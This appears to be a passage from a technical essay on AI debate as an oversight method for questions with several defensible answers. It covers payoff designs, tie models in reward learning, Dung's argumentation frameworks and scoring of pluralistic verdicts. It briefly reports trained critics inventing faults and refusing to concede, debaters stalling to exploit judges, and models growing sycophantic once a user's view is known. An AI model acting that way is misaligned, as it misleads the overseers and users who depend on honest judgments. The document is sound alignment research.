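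A debate could test the claim that several answers are defensible in a similar way. A proposer lists the answers it considers defensible, and a critic wins by showing any of the following:

- one of the listed answers fails;
- the list leaves out a defensible answer;
- one answer is clearly stronger than the rest.

If the critic succeeds, it receives +1 and the proposer receives −1. If it fails, they receive the reverse. The payoffs add to zero, and a pluralistic verdict now has a winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes debate in the same general form, in which one AI answers a question and another disputes the answer for opposite payoffs. Under the paper's definition, a protocol succeeds if the first AI answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game. To extend this to contested questions, developers would ask which answers are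 defensible, so that "both" could be the correct reply.

The proposer should also be free to claim that only one answer is defensible, and the critic should then win if it successfully defends another. Otherwise one kind of claim would be harder to attack than the other, and the proposer would choose that kind. If a claim survives with probability s, the proposer's expected reward is 2s − 1. This table uses invented probabilities to show how the proposer might choose when the judge is competent.

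| Question | Proposer's claim | Chance that it survives | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Only "one box" is defensible | 35% | −0.3 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both answers are defensible | 70% | +0.4 |
| Cause of warming | Only a human cause is defensible | 95% | +0.9 |
| Cause of warming | Both answers are defensible | 5% | −0.9 |

The proposer would learn to make pluralistic claims about Newcomb's problem but not about global warming, without anyone setting a special payoff for ties. The critic would learn to look for the specific fault in a claim. Of the three payoffs, this one gives the best incentives in theory, although it requires much more of the judge.

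Giving the critic several ways to win can leave the proposer with almost no reward for a sound claim. Suppose each of the three attacks has an independent 20% chance of fooling the judge when the claim is sound. A critic who tries all three wins 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, so a sound claim earns the proposer only about +0.02 on average. If the critic has to commit to one attack at the start, a sound claim earns +0.6 on average. A critic who charges that the list omits an answer can always think of another one, such as deciding Newcomb's problem by tossing a coin, so the critic should have to defend the extra answer against the proposer's objections.

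The critic may instead argue that one answer is clearly stronger, and a judge can agree while still regarding the weaker answer as defensible. Rewarding the critic then teaches the proposer to avoid a true pluralistic claim, but denying the critic the reward leaves the difference in strength out of the verdict. The proposer could avoid both problems by including the ranking in its claim, for example that both answers are defensible but "one box" has somewhat better support. The critic could then attack the ranking as well.

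Developers would still have to tell the judge what "clearly" means. The judge will accept few pluralistic claims if small differences count, but nearly all of them if only overwhelming differences count, and then the proposer can win by calling everything contested. Irving and colleagues found this balance hard to monitor for pleas of ignorance.

The critic earns nothing by admitting that a list is sound, so it would have an incentive to invent faults, like the critics in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates. The judge would have no answer key to check the critic's claims against.

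### When both debaters give the same answer

Debaters who choose their own answers may choose the same one. The judge then has no rival answers to compare, each debater's expected reward is 0, and neither gains much by finding faults in their shared answer. Agreement is likely late in training, when the model has settled on an answer. It is also likely at the start, because one model plays both sides, but early agreement is not evidence that the answer is good.

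One reply is that 0 is only the middle of the range, so training can still push the model to try other answers that might earn more. This is true, but debaters who agree produce little criticism to learn from. Another reply is to discard these debates and sample again. If the model answers "one box" 95% of the time, two independent answers differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of attempts, so it takes about ten attempts to get a usable debate. At 99%, it takes about fifty. Researchers who favour resampling say that training is probably finished once the answers rarely differ. On Newcomb's problem, though, the model may give the same answer almost every time only because it has learned which way the judge leans.

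Developers could instead give the debaters an extra reward for variety early in training and phase it out later. They could also sample rare answers more often than the model would give them, and reduce the weight of those debates to compensate. If "two boxes" has a 5% chance but the developers sample it half the time, each debate with that answer gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. Both methods keep the rival answer appearing in training, but neither changes which answer the judge rewards.

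Assigning the answers in advance guarantees disagreement, at least when the question has a short list of possible answers. Breaking ties in favour of the debater who answers first also discourages copying. But if the first debater has taken the best answer, the second has to defend a worse one, and the judge may learn to trust whoever spoke first.

A more elaborate proposal uses four debaters: two writers, who each give an answer, and two advocates, who argue for those answers before the judge. A coin toss, which only the writers see, makes one of them the proponent. The judge gives each answer a probability of being right. The proponent receives the probability for its own answer, and the other writer receives minus that amount. Each advocate receives the probability for its side's answer minus the probability for the other. If the proponent's answer gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, the writers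 receive +0.7 and −0.7 and the advocates +0.4 and −0.4. The judge doesn't know which writer is the proponent, so it has no reason to trust either side in advance. The proponent still earns a reward for a good answer when both writers give it.

The four-debater scheme would suit contested questions better if the judge reported the probability that each answer is defensible. "One box" and "two boxes" can both be defensible with probability 0.9, although they can't both be right with that probability. A proponent would then receive +0.9 for either answer and would have no reason to prefer the judge's favourite. The advocates would receive 0 each, and either could still gain by refuting the other. No test of this variation or the original scheme has been published.

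Agreement is less of a problem in the simpler format with a proposer and a critic, because the critic's task is to attack the claim even if it would have made the same claim itself.

### How reward models learn from ties

People can't judge every debate in a large training run, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a reward model scores each answer. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a judge has marked one as better, so the developers have to decide how to train it on ties.

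The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then

P(A wins) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning, which leaves no probability for a tie. A common workaround, the half-win convention, counts each tie as half a win for each answer. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this convention to earlier work on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. The convention is simple, but *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

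Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. The statisticians Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge may be unable to perceive a small difference. Their model includes a threshold, α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)
P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)
P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley–Terry rule for the ratio between the two chances of winning. It makes the probability of a tie proportional to the square root of their product:

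P(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(B wins) = e^(−d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)
P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which makes α = ln 3 (about 1.1) and ν = 1. With these values and a true score gap of d = 1, the models give the following results.

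| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap that Bradley–Terry learns if ties count as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.1% | none | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 0.77 |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 0.50 |

The last column adds half the ties to A's wins. Under Rao–Kupper this gives 47.5 + 20.8 = 68.3%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.77 in a Bradley–Terry model.

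The two extensions also imply different results for the decided comparisons. A wins 73% of those under Davidson's model, the same share as under Bradley–Terry, but 81% under Rao–Kupper. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains why. Davidson's model separates the chance of a tie from who wins otherwise, while the Rao–Kupper threshold affects both.

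Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that under Rao–Kupper the learned gap is always smaller than the true one. They assume that a judge who sees no difference but has to name a winner picks at random, which on average has the same effect as counting half-wins. Forcing a winner therefore makes the reward model underestimate real strength gaps, as well as adding noise to close calls. Small gaps shrink most in proportion, by about a quarter at these settings. Under Davidson's model, every gap is cut in half. A judge who leans towards one side would not break ties at random, however, so on contested questions the error could also favour that side.

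Liu and colleagues found that models trained with a tie option did better than models trained with plain Bradley–Terry. Other language models supplied the tie labels, so the result doesn't show how well the method captures human ties. Chen and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to the ordinary method made translations and summaries worse. The same pairs didn't do this when Rao–Kupper or Davidson replaced Bradley–Terry, because training then pushed the score gap on a tied pair towards zero instead of treating one answer as the winner.

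Both extensions assume that ties become more likely as the scores get closer, which suits the ties in those experiments. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two replies to a request for help with an outdoor running routine contain almost the same follow-up question. For translations, Chen and colleagues chose the pairs with the closest scores on an automatic measure of quality as ties. Neither set of ties resembles a judge's finding that two opposed answers to Newcomb's problem are both defensible.

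Votes on Chatbot Arena only loosely fit the assumption that a draw means the two sides are equal. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three sets of its comparisons, in which 30% to 40% were draws. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings barely predicted whether they would draw. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the most subjective questions produced winners more often. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions. Two unequal chatbots can give equally good replies to an easy question, so these findings are stronger evidence against treating a draw as a sign of equal chatbots than against treating it as a sign of equal replies.

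*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ties concentrate where users' preferences between two chatbots are weak, which is closer to what the models assume. But Ameli and colleagues found that a single tie parameter fitted the Chatbot Arena data badly, with errors above 10% on ties, and that the fit was far better when the parameter could vary between pairs of chatbots. The gap between two chatbots' scores evidently explains only part of why people declare ties. Users may even declare fewer ties on contested questions, if they treat them as they treat subjective ones.

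A pluralistic verdict needs to record whether each answer is defensible, and even a perfect model of ties would leave this out. All three models use only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A tie between two well-argued answers to Newcomb's problem has the same effect on training as a tie between two answers that misunderstand the puzzle. To reward the well-argued pair, the judge would have to assess each answer separately.

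## Testing which answers survive the arguments

A judge can assess each answer separately by recording which arguments the debaters made, which arguments attack which, and which attacks went unanswered. Abstract argumentation, a branch of AI research on reasoning with conflicting information, has rules for determining from such a record which arguments a person can still maintain. The rules come from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). A judge could use them to decide from the transcript whether an answer is "defensible", instead of relying on an overall impression. Dung did not write about AI debate, and no published training run has used his rules to reward debaters, so the verdicts below are a proposal.

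### Arguments, attacks and extensions

Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. An attack may contradict another argument's conclusion, or it may deny that the argument's reason supports its conclusion. The framework ignores everything else about the arguments, including how good they are. Its main definitions are:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member.
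- A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The grounded extension starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds every argument that the set defends, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add.

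A preferred extension is a position that someone can hold consistently against every objection in the record, and there may be several. The grounded extension is unique and contains what a very cautious reasoner would accept.

A judge could call an answer defensible if at least one preferred extension contains an argument for it. The answer wins outright if the same argument is in every preferred extension, and it fails if no preferred extension contains any argument for it. The judge gives a pluralistic verdict when different answers survive in different extensions.

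### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Suppose a debate on Newcomb's problem opens with the main argument for each answer:

- **a**: Take one box, because doing so is strong evidence that it holds the million.
- **b**: Take both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box.

Arguments a and b attack each other because their conclusions conflict. The set {a} is admissible because a attacks its only attacker, and {b} is admissible for the same reason. The set {a, b} is not conflict-free, so {a} and {b} are the two preferred extensions, and both answers are defensible. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker.

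The debater for one box then adds an objection, **c**, that people who follow the reasoning in b reliably leave with less money, and that a rational principle would not have this result. If nobody replies, c enters the grounded extension. It attacks b, which is the only attacker of a, so a enters too, and "one box" is the only answer that survives.

Finally, the debater arguing for two boxes replies with **d**: the predictor had already left those people's opaque box empty, so taking it alone would have earned them nothing. This attacks c, so b becomes defensible again.

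| Arguments so far | Preferred extensions | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | {a} and {b} | empty | Both answers are defensible |
| c attacks b | {a, c} | {a, c} | "One box" wins |
| d attacks c | {a, d} and {b, d} | {d} | Both answers are defensible |

In the last row, d belongs to both preferred extensions. The debater for one box can keep a but has to give up c, and the judge could include this concession in the verdict.

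The grounded extension alone would be a poor test of which answers are defensible. Suppose someone also proposes deciding by a coin toss, and a and b both attack this proposal while it attacks neither. With only these three arguments, the grounded extension is empty, so it doesn't separate the coin toss from the two serious answers. The preferred extensions do, because they are still {a} and {b}, and neither contains the coin toss.

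### Graded strength

An argument either belongs to an extension or doesn't, so this test can't show that one defensible answer has better support than another. Graded methods give each argument a number instead. One simple rule, known as the h-categoriser, is

strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + the summed strength of its attackers).

An argument that nothing attacks has strength 1. When only a and b are present, they have the same strength x, where x = 1/(1 + x). This gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so each stands at about 0.618. Once c is added with strength 1, the equations are

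a = 1 / (1 + b)
b = 1 / (2 + a).

Substituting the second into the first gives a² + 2a − 2 = 0. The solution is a = √3 − 1, or about 0.73, so b is about 0.37.

The reply d reduces c to 0.5, which puts a at about 0.69 and b at about 0.46. Dung's test now restores b completely, but the graded rule still penalises b for an objection that its defender has refuted. Two objections refuted in this way count for 0.5 each, so together they lower b to 0.37, the same score it gets with one unanswered objection. A debater trained on this rule would gain by deliberately raising bad objections.

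An answer's strength also depends on how many answers are competing. Three evenly matched answers that all attack one another each have a strength of 0.5, and four each have about 0.43. If the judge required a strength of 0.6, it would accept both of two evenly matched answers but none of three. The judge should therefore compare the answers with one another rather than with a fixed threshold.

### Systems that build the graph with language models

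In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had language models build such graphs to decide whether claims were true. A model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and in some versions does the same for each of those arguments. It then scores every argument between 0 and 1. The claim also has a starting score, either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.

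A formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores. It first computes the joint force of the attackers, A, as 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over all of them, and the joint force of the supporters, S, in the same way. If v is the claim's starting score, its final strength is

v + (1 − v)(S − A) if the supporters are stronger,
v − v(A − S) if the attackers are stronger.

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking argument scores 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the formula would give the claim 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. Scores above 0.5 count as true, so this claim would too.

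The method was tested on three sets of 500 claims, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. With GPT-4o mini, one layer of arguments and the model's own starting scores, its accuracy on the three sets, in that order, was 81%, 74% and 71%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 79%, 75% and 72%. With neutral starting scores, the method's accuracy fell to 74%, 66% and 62%.

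The verdict therefore depended heavily on the model's starting score for the claim. This is a particular problem for contested questions, because when the attacking and supporting arguments are equally strong, DF-QuAD returns the starting score unchanged. If the judge gives a starting score of 60% to the claim that a rational person takes one box, and the arguments balance, the score stays at 60% and the judge declares the claim true.

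The method's clearer advantage is that people can dispute a specific part of the decision. In one example, a user spots a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict from false to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, built graphs from records of real debates, including online debates, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. Their method generates arguments from each speaker's perspective and scores each argument's validity separately from its relevance to its target. A decision model, which returns a probability instead of text, provides the claim's starting score. They tested the method on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about how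 the debates ended.

| Method (graphs have two layers of arguments) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method | 64.6% |
| Language model alone | 74.4% |
| Han and colleagues' method, neutral starting scores | 74.8% |
| Language model given the finished graph | 75.1% |
| Decision model alone | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' method, decision model's starting scores | 78.4% |

The formula did better than a language model that saw the same graph, which is some reason to compute the verdict instead of asking a judge for it. But it improved on the decision model by only 1.4 points, and the improvement was largest where the decision model was unsure. Where that model was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

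Graphs helped most on uncertain cases, which is encouraging because contested questions should be among them. However, the correct label in these datasets is the recorded outcome, such as which side gained more audience support. The experiment therefore shows that a graph can help predict who won, but not that it can identify which answers deserve to survive.

The prototype in *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) comes closest to giving a pluralistic verdict. Three language-model agents represent a firm's concerns with client relations, risk and finance. Given a query, each agent interprets the firm's past dealings with a client and may attack the others' interpretations. A program then computes the grounded extension. If one interpretation survives, the system bases its reply on that one. If several survive, it combines them, and if none survive, it reports the conflict.

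Four queries produced zero, two, three and six attacks. The six came from a query about how to prepare for a quarterly review, where each of the three agents attacked both of the others. The system therefore presented all three recommendations and explained that the choice depended on the firm's priorities. Sadowski and Chudziak offer this only as a demonstration and do not claim it works better than simpler methods.

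### Drawing the graph is already a judgment

Dung's rules are impartial and always give the same result for the same graph, but the judge draws the graph, so its lean towards one answer can influence the verdict through the attacks it records. In the Newcomb debate, if the judge decides that c merely repeats a and merges the two, b survives without d. If the judge instead thinks that a answers b but b does not answer a, it records an attack in one direction only, and "one box" wins before anyone raises c.

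Missing attacks can also hide a disagreement. Sadowski and Chudziak cite the question of whether a client's renewal was a success as an example of a conflict that a system should report. When they asked their prototype a similar question, whether a price concession to the client had been a good decision, the agents made no attacks, and the system combined their assessments.

Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, propose extracting the arguments, attacks, supports and starting strengths directly from the text of a debate. A model may not do this reliably. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), language models ranked the arguments in debates without being told which arguments attacked or supported which. Their rankings only partly matched those of a graded formula, and they varied with the length of the debate and the order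 of the arguments. The experiment didn't test extraction, but extraction requires a model to recognise the same relations.

If a judge publishes its graph, others can at least challenge these decisions. The debater arguing for taking two boxes could object that the judge left out an attack, which is a narrower dispute than whether the judge's overall impression was fair.

### When the debate stops

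The verdict on Newcomb's problem changed with each new argument, and an unanswered objection to d would eliminate "two boxes" again. Dung presents his theory as an account of the saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best". If the debaters can always find another reply, the verdict depends on when the judge ends the debate.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse this problem with a simplified model of debate. The world is a list of features, the debaters take turns revealing one feature each, and the judge updates its belief after each turn. In what they call an unstable debate, the outcome remains uncertain until the very end.

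In one of their examples, ten hidden digits are each 0 or 1, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. The judge thinks each digit has only a 1% chance of being a 1, but all ten are 1s. Before the debate, the judge gives "odd" a probability of 9%. It raises this to 92% after seeing the first digit, lowers it to 7% after the second, and raises it to 93% after the third. Because the judge never expects another 1, it is confident after each digit but switches its answer after the next.

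If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If there is even one more relevant feature than each debater can reveal, the error can be as large as possible. On a contested question, nobody knows how many considerations are relevant, so we can't tell how long the debate needs to be.

The question about the digits has a definite answer, yet the judge switches between answers just as it might on Newcomb's problem. The judge's switching is therefore not evidence that both answers are defensible.

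Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes their rewards significantly, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. A judge could apply this test to pluralistic verdicts by running the debate in both orders and accepting the verdict only if the same answers survive.

They also show when a debate can safely stop early. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence whose effects on the judge add up, and each debater presents its strongest evidence first. If the losing debater's latest argument shifted the judge by 0.2 units and five rounds remain, that debater can gain at most another 1.0 units. The judge can stop if that gain would not change the winner. The method works better for a list of pros and cons than for Newcomb's problem, where a late reply such as d can cancel an earlier objection.

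### Trivial attacks

A debater can also exploit a limit on the number of turns. Kovařík and Carey describe debaters who stall by raising plausible objections that each take one or more rounds to refute. The judge may run out of patience and go with a wrong first impression.

Even with unlimited time, a weak answer can survive if the judge records its defender's replies too generously. An anniversary article on Dung's work, *On the acceptability of arguments ... 25 years later*, gives an example about vaccination that shows how:

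1. One side argues for vaccination because it saves lives.
2. The other argues against it because independent sources report serious side effects.
3. Major medical organisations say that the sources' claims lack adequate evidence.
4. The sources say that the organisations are unreliable because they have conflicts of interest.

The first two arguments attack each other, the third and fourth attack each other, and the third also attacks the second. This graph has three preferred extensions, and the case against vaccination survives in one of them. It is therefore defensible by the test above, although its only protection from the medical organisations' objection is an unproven accusation. Someone who denies that humans caused global warming could protect that answer the same way, by accusing the scientists who measured the cooling of the stratosphere.

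Sadowski and Chudziak warn that an agent that attacks everything would reduce their system to trivial mutual conflict. They told the agents to attack only when they had a genuine reason related to the query, and saw no indiscriminate attacks in their four queries. But they did not reward those agents for winning. Kenton and colleagues did reward their critics for winning, and late in training those critics rarely conceded, even when told to be honest.

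A stronger remedy is to count an attack only if the attacking argument is credible enough. Han and colleagues do this in a second system, which checks facts against evidence from the web. When two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. In one case, the system had to decide whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article's text attributed the injury to vomiting. The system rated the credibility of the text at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the text defeated the headline and the system correctly answered no.

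This rule would reject the accusation against the medical organisations if the judge found it less credible than their objection. But it also prevents two arguments from attacking each other, so there can be only one preferred extension, with no rival positions to choose between. If two contradictory pieces of evidence are equally credible, neither attacks the other, and the system may accept both. In practice, the rule often had no effect. With ten pieces of evidence per question, the grounded extension included all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset.

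A version for contested questions could let two conflicting arguments attack each other when their credibility scores are close, and otherwise let only the more credible one attack. The arguments for taking one box and two boxes in Newcomb's problem could then both survive, while a baseless accusation would not protect a weak answer. The developers would have to decide how close the scores must be. If they allowed too wide a margin, a baseless accusation would protect a weak answer again.

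## Scoring a verdict that lists the defensible answers

Once a judge has decided which answers are defensible, it can report them as a set verdict. The verdict might be {one box, two boxes} on Newcomb's problem and {humans} on the cause of global warming. To reward such a verdict, developers need a list of the answers they accept as defensible, called the reference set, and a rule for comparing the judge's list with it. No published training run has done this in debate. The scoring rules below come from statistics and research on pluralistic alignment, and applying them to debate is a proposal.

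### Which answers count as reasonable

The formal definition of Overton pluralism comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They borrow the name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x and possible answers y, their definitions are:

- A correct answer is one that someone can verify conclusively, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept.
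- A reasonable answer is one with suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or one that large parts of the population would accept.
- The window, W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers to x.
- A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in W(x).
- A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), so that its output is exactly the window.

The verdict must list exactly the reasonable answers, so a model can fail by leaving out a reasonable answer or by adding an unreasonable one.

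An answer counts as reasonable if it has either some evidence or enough popular support. The claim that natural causes produced most of the recent warming lacks evidence, but a large part of the public believes it, so it falls within the window of reasonable answers. Read literally, the definition then requires an Overton-pluralistic model to include it.

Sorensen and colleagues partly guard against this result. They introduce the window for questions without a single established correct answer, and they let developers restrict it further. But they do not state in their definitions that a correct answer removes its rivals from the window. They acknowledge that a badly drawn window could produce false balance, and suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has.

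Popular support makes more sense as a test of whether an answer is defensible when the question depends on values. If many people think that animals' suffering counts for little compared with medical progress, a judge considering experiments on pigs has a reason to examine that view. But an objection to that view could be sound however many people share the view. Developers could use popularity to find candidate answers for debate, but not to test whether they are defensible.

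Some factual questions may also have several legitimate answers, depending on which sources and authorities a person recognises, according to *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026). Its dataset contains 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. None of the four language models it tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason at length hurt more often than it helped. Such a dataset could supply reference sets for factual questions, but a disagreement between sources doesn't make every answer defensible. People who deny that humans caused global warming, for example, can also cite sources.

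### Precision and recall

Let V be the judge's list and R the reference set. Two fractions describe how well they match:

precision = (answers in both V and R) / (answers in V)
recall = (answers in both V and R) / (answers in R).

Padding the list with indefensible answers lowers precision, and omitting defensible ones lowers recall. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani, calls recall "coverage" and precision "validity". Wu and Bodhwani argue that evaluators must pair the two, because a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including views that nobody supports.

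Training needs a single number. The usual choice is a weighted combination called the F-measure, where P is precision, R is now recall and β sets how much recall matters:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

F1 (β = 1) weights precision and recall equally, while F0.5 (β = 0.5) gives more weight to precision. The scores below use {one box, two boxes} as the reference set.

| Verdict on Newcomb's problem | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
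|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One box, two boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One box, two boxes, toss a coin | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Under F1, a judge that adds one indefensible answer scores higher than a judge that leaves out one defensible answer. F0.5 reverses the order. For a reference set of n answers, where n is at least two, one omission scores higher than one indefensible addition only if β² is less than (n − 1)/n. F1 never meets this condition. With two answers, β has to be below about 0.71.

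On the question of what is causing global warming, the reference set contains only human activity. A judge who lists only that answer scores 1 under both F1 and F0.5. Adding natural causes as a second defensible answer lowers the F1 score to 0.67 and the F0.5 score to 0.56.

By choosing β, developers also set how confident a judge should be before it lists another answer. Suppose a judge is certain that "one box" is defensible and thinks there is a probability q that the reference set also includes "two boxes". Under F1, its expected score is 1 − q/3 if it lists only "one box" and 2/3 + q/3 if it lists both, so it should list both when q is above 50%. Under F0.5, the threshold rises to 8/11, or about 73%.

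They could set that standard more openly by scoring each listed answer separately, with +1 if it is in the reference set and −c if it is not. The judge should then list an answer whenever its probability of being defensible exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 75% whatever else is on the list, but under F0.5 it rises from 73% to 76% if the judge is already certain of two answers instead of one. The disadvantage of separate scoring is that the total grows with the length of the list, so a judge could score higher by splitting one defensible answer into two.

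### When only one listed answer can be true

Statisticians have a different score for lists, designed for classifiers that may name several categories when they can't narrow the answer to one. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) starts with a rule that gives a list a score of x = 1/n if it contains the true category, where n is the number of categories listed, and 0 otherwise.

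Under this rule, a doctor who always answers "ill or healthy" scores 0.5, the same as a doctor who tosses a coin earns on average. Many patients would prefer the doctor who admits not knowing. Zaffalon and colleagues therefore adjust x with a function that represents aversion to risk. Two versions are

u65(x) = 1.6x − 0.6x²
u80(x) = 2.2x − 1.2x².

Both u65 and u80 leave scores of 0 and 1 unchanged. A list of two answers that includes the true one scores 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80. With three answers, the scores are 0.47 and 0.60. If only two answers are possible and the judge gives the likelier one probability p, naming it alone scores p on average, so under u65 the judge should list both when p is below 0.65.

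This scoring works well when evidence is thin and exactly one answer is true. A wrong answer then scores lower than an admission of doubt, and a needlessly long list also loses points. The score requires one true answer, so it does not fit Newcomb's problem if both answers are defensible. If developers counted either answer as the true one, "one box" alone would score 1, while the complete verdict, which lists both, would score only 0.65 or 0.80. If they instead chose "one box" as the true answer, "two boxes" alone would score 0, and the complete verdict would still score lower than "one box".

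A verdict that lists several answers can mean either "one of these is right, but I can't tell which" or "each of these is defensible". Shortening the first kind of list makes it more informative if the truth is still on it, but shortening the second kind may remove a defensible answer. The developers therefore need a different score for each kind.

### Reference sets from surveys

One way to build a reference set is to ask people for their views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, did this for OvertonBench, a test of how many viewpoints a language model's response represents. They recruited 1,208 participants in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. Each participant took three of 60 questions, and for each question did the following:

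1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight language models represented it;
3. voted on at least ten other participants' statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

An algorithm grouped participants who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the fraction of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions.

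A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted regulation but affirmed gun rights. A response representing only these two views would score 2/6, or 0.33. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, which would give the same response about 0.66. Weighting reduces the penalty for omitting a rare view, but it also rewards siding with the majority, and a view's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is defensible.

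The eight models averaged 0.39, after adjustment for differences between questions. Responses that each covered exactly one viewpoint would have averaged 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it would have raised the score to only 0.69. The weighted average was 0.48, and seven of the eight models scored below the 0.52 that a response would earn by covering only the largest group. Part of the shortfall may come from the ratings, since people who share a view do not always agree on whether a response represents it.

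Rewarding political neutrality might not lead models to cover more viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with another study's ratings of political slant, for the seven models and 15 questions the two had in common. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to strike people as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but it is plausible because a model can seem neutral by giving one centrist answer that leaves out everyone else's. Similarly, a judge could sound balanced on Newcomb's problem by writing that the matter is complex, without naming either answer.

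Repeating such a survey for every new model is expensive, so they tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. The predicted ratings put the models in a similar order to people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

OvertonBench measures recall and doesn't directly penalize adding views that nobody holds, although padding might lower the ratings if it buries people's views. Its reference sets also contain whatever views the participants held, because nobody tested those views against objections. That does little harm on questions about values, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose deliberately. But a similar survey on why the planet is warming would probably find a group who blame natural causes, and a judge who omitted their answer would score lower on recall.

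### Reference sets from online discussions

Online discussions supply many more views than a survey can. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's response covers.

Researchers found that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is revealed, a form of sycophancy. A judge may have the same weakness, so developers should keep the asker's opinion out of the debate.

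One peer reviewer objected that the method mostly records whether a view is present, not how common it is. That is an advantage for scoring a set verdict, which ignores popularity. Reviewers also asked for evidence that people would regard high-scoring responses as more pluralistic, and that the automatic matching of claims is reliable. Mundada and colleagues replied that they had run further checks, including a human evaluation of the matching, and that their findings held. A separate limitation is that Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

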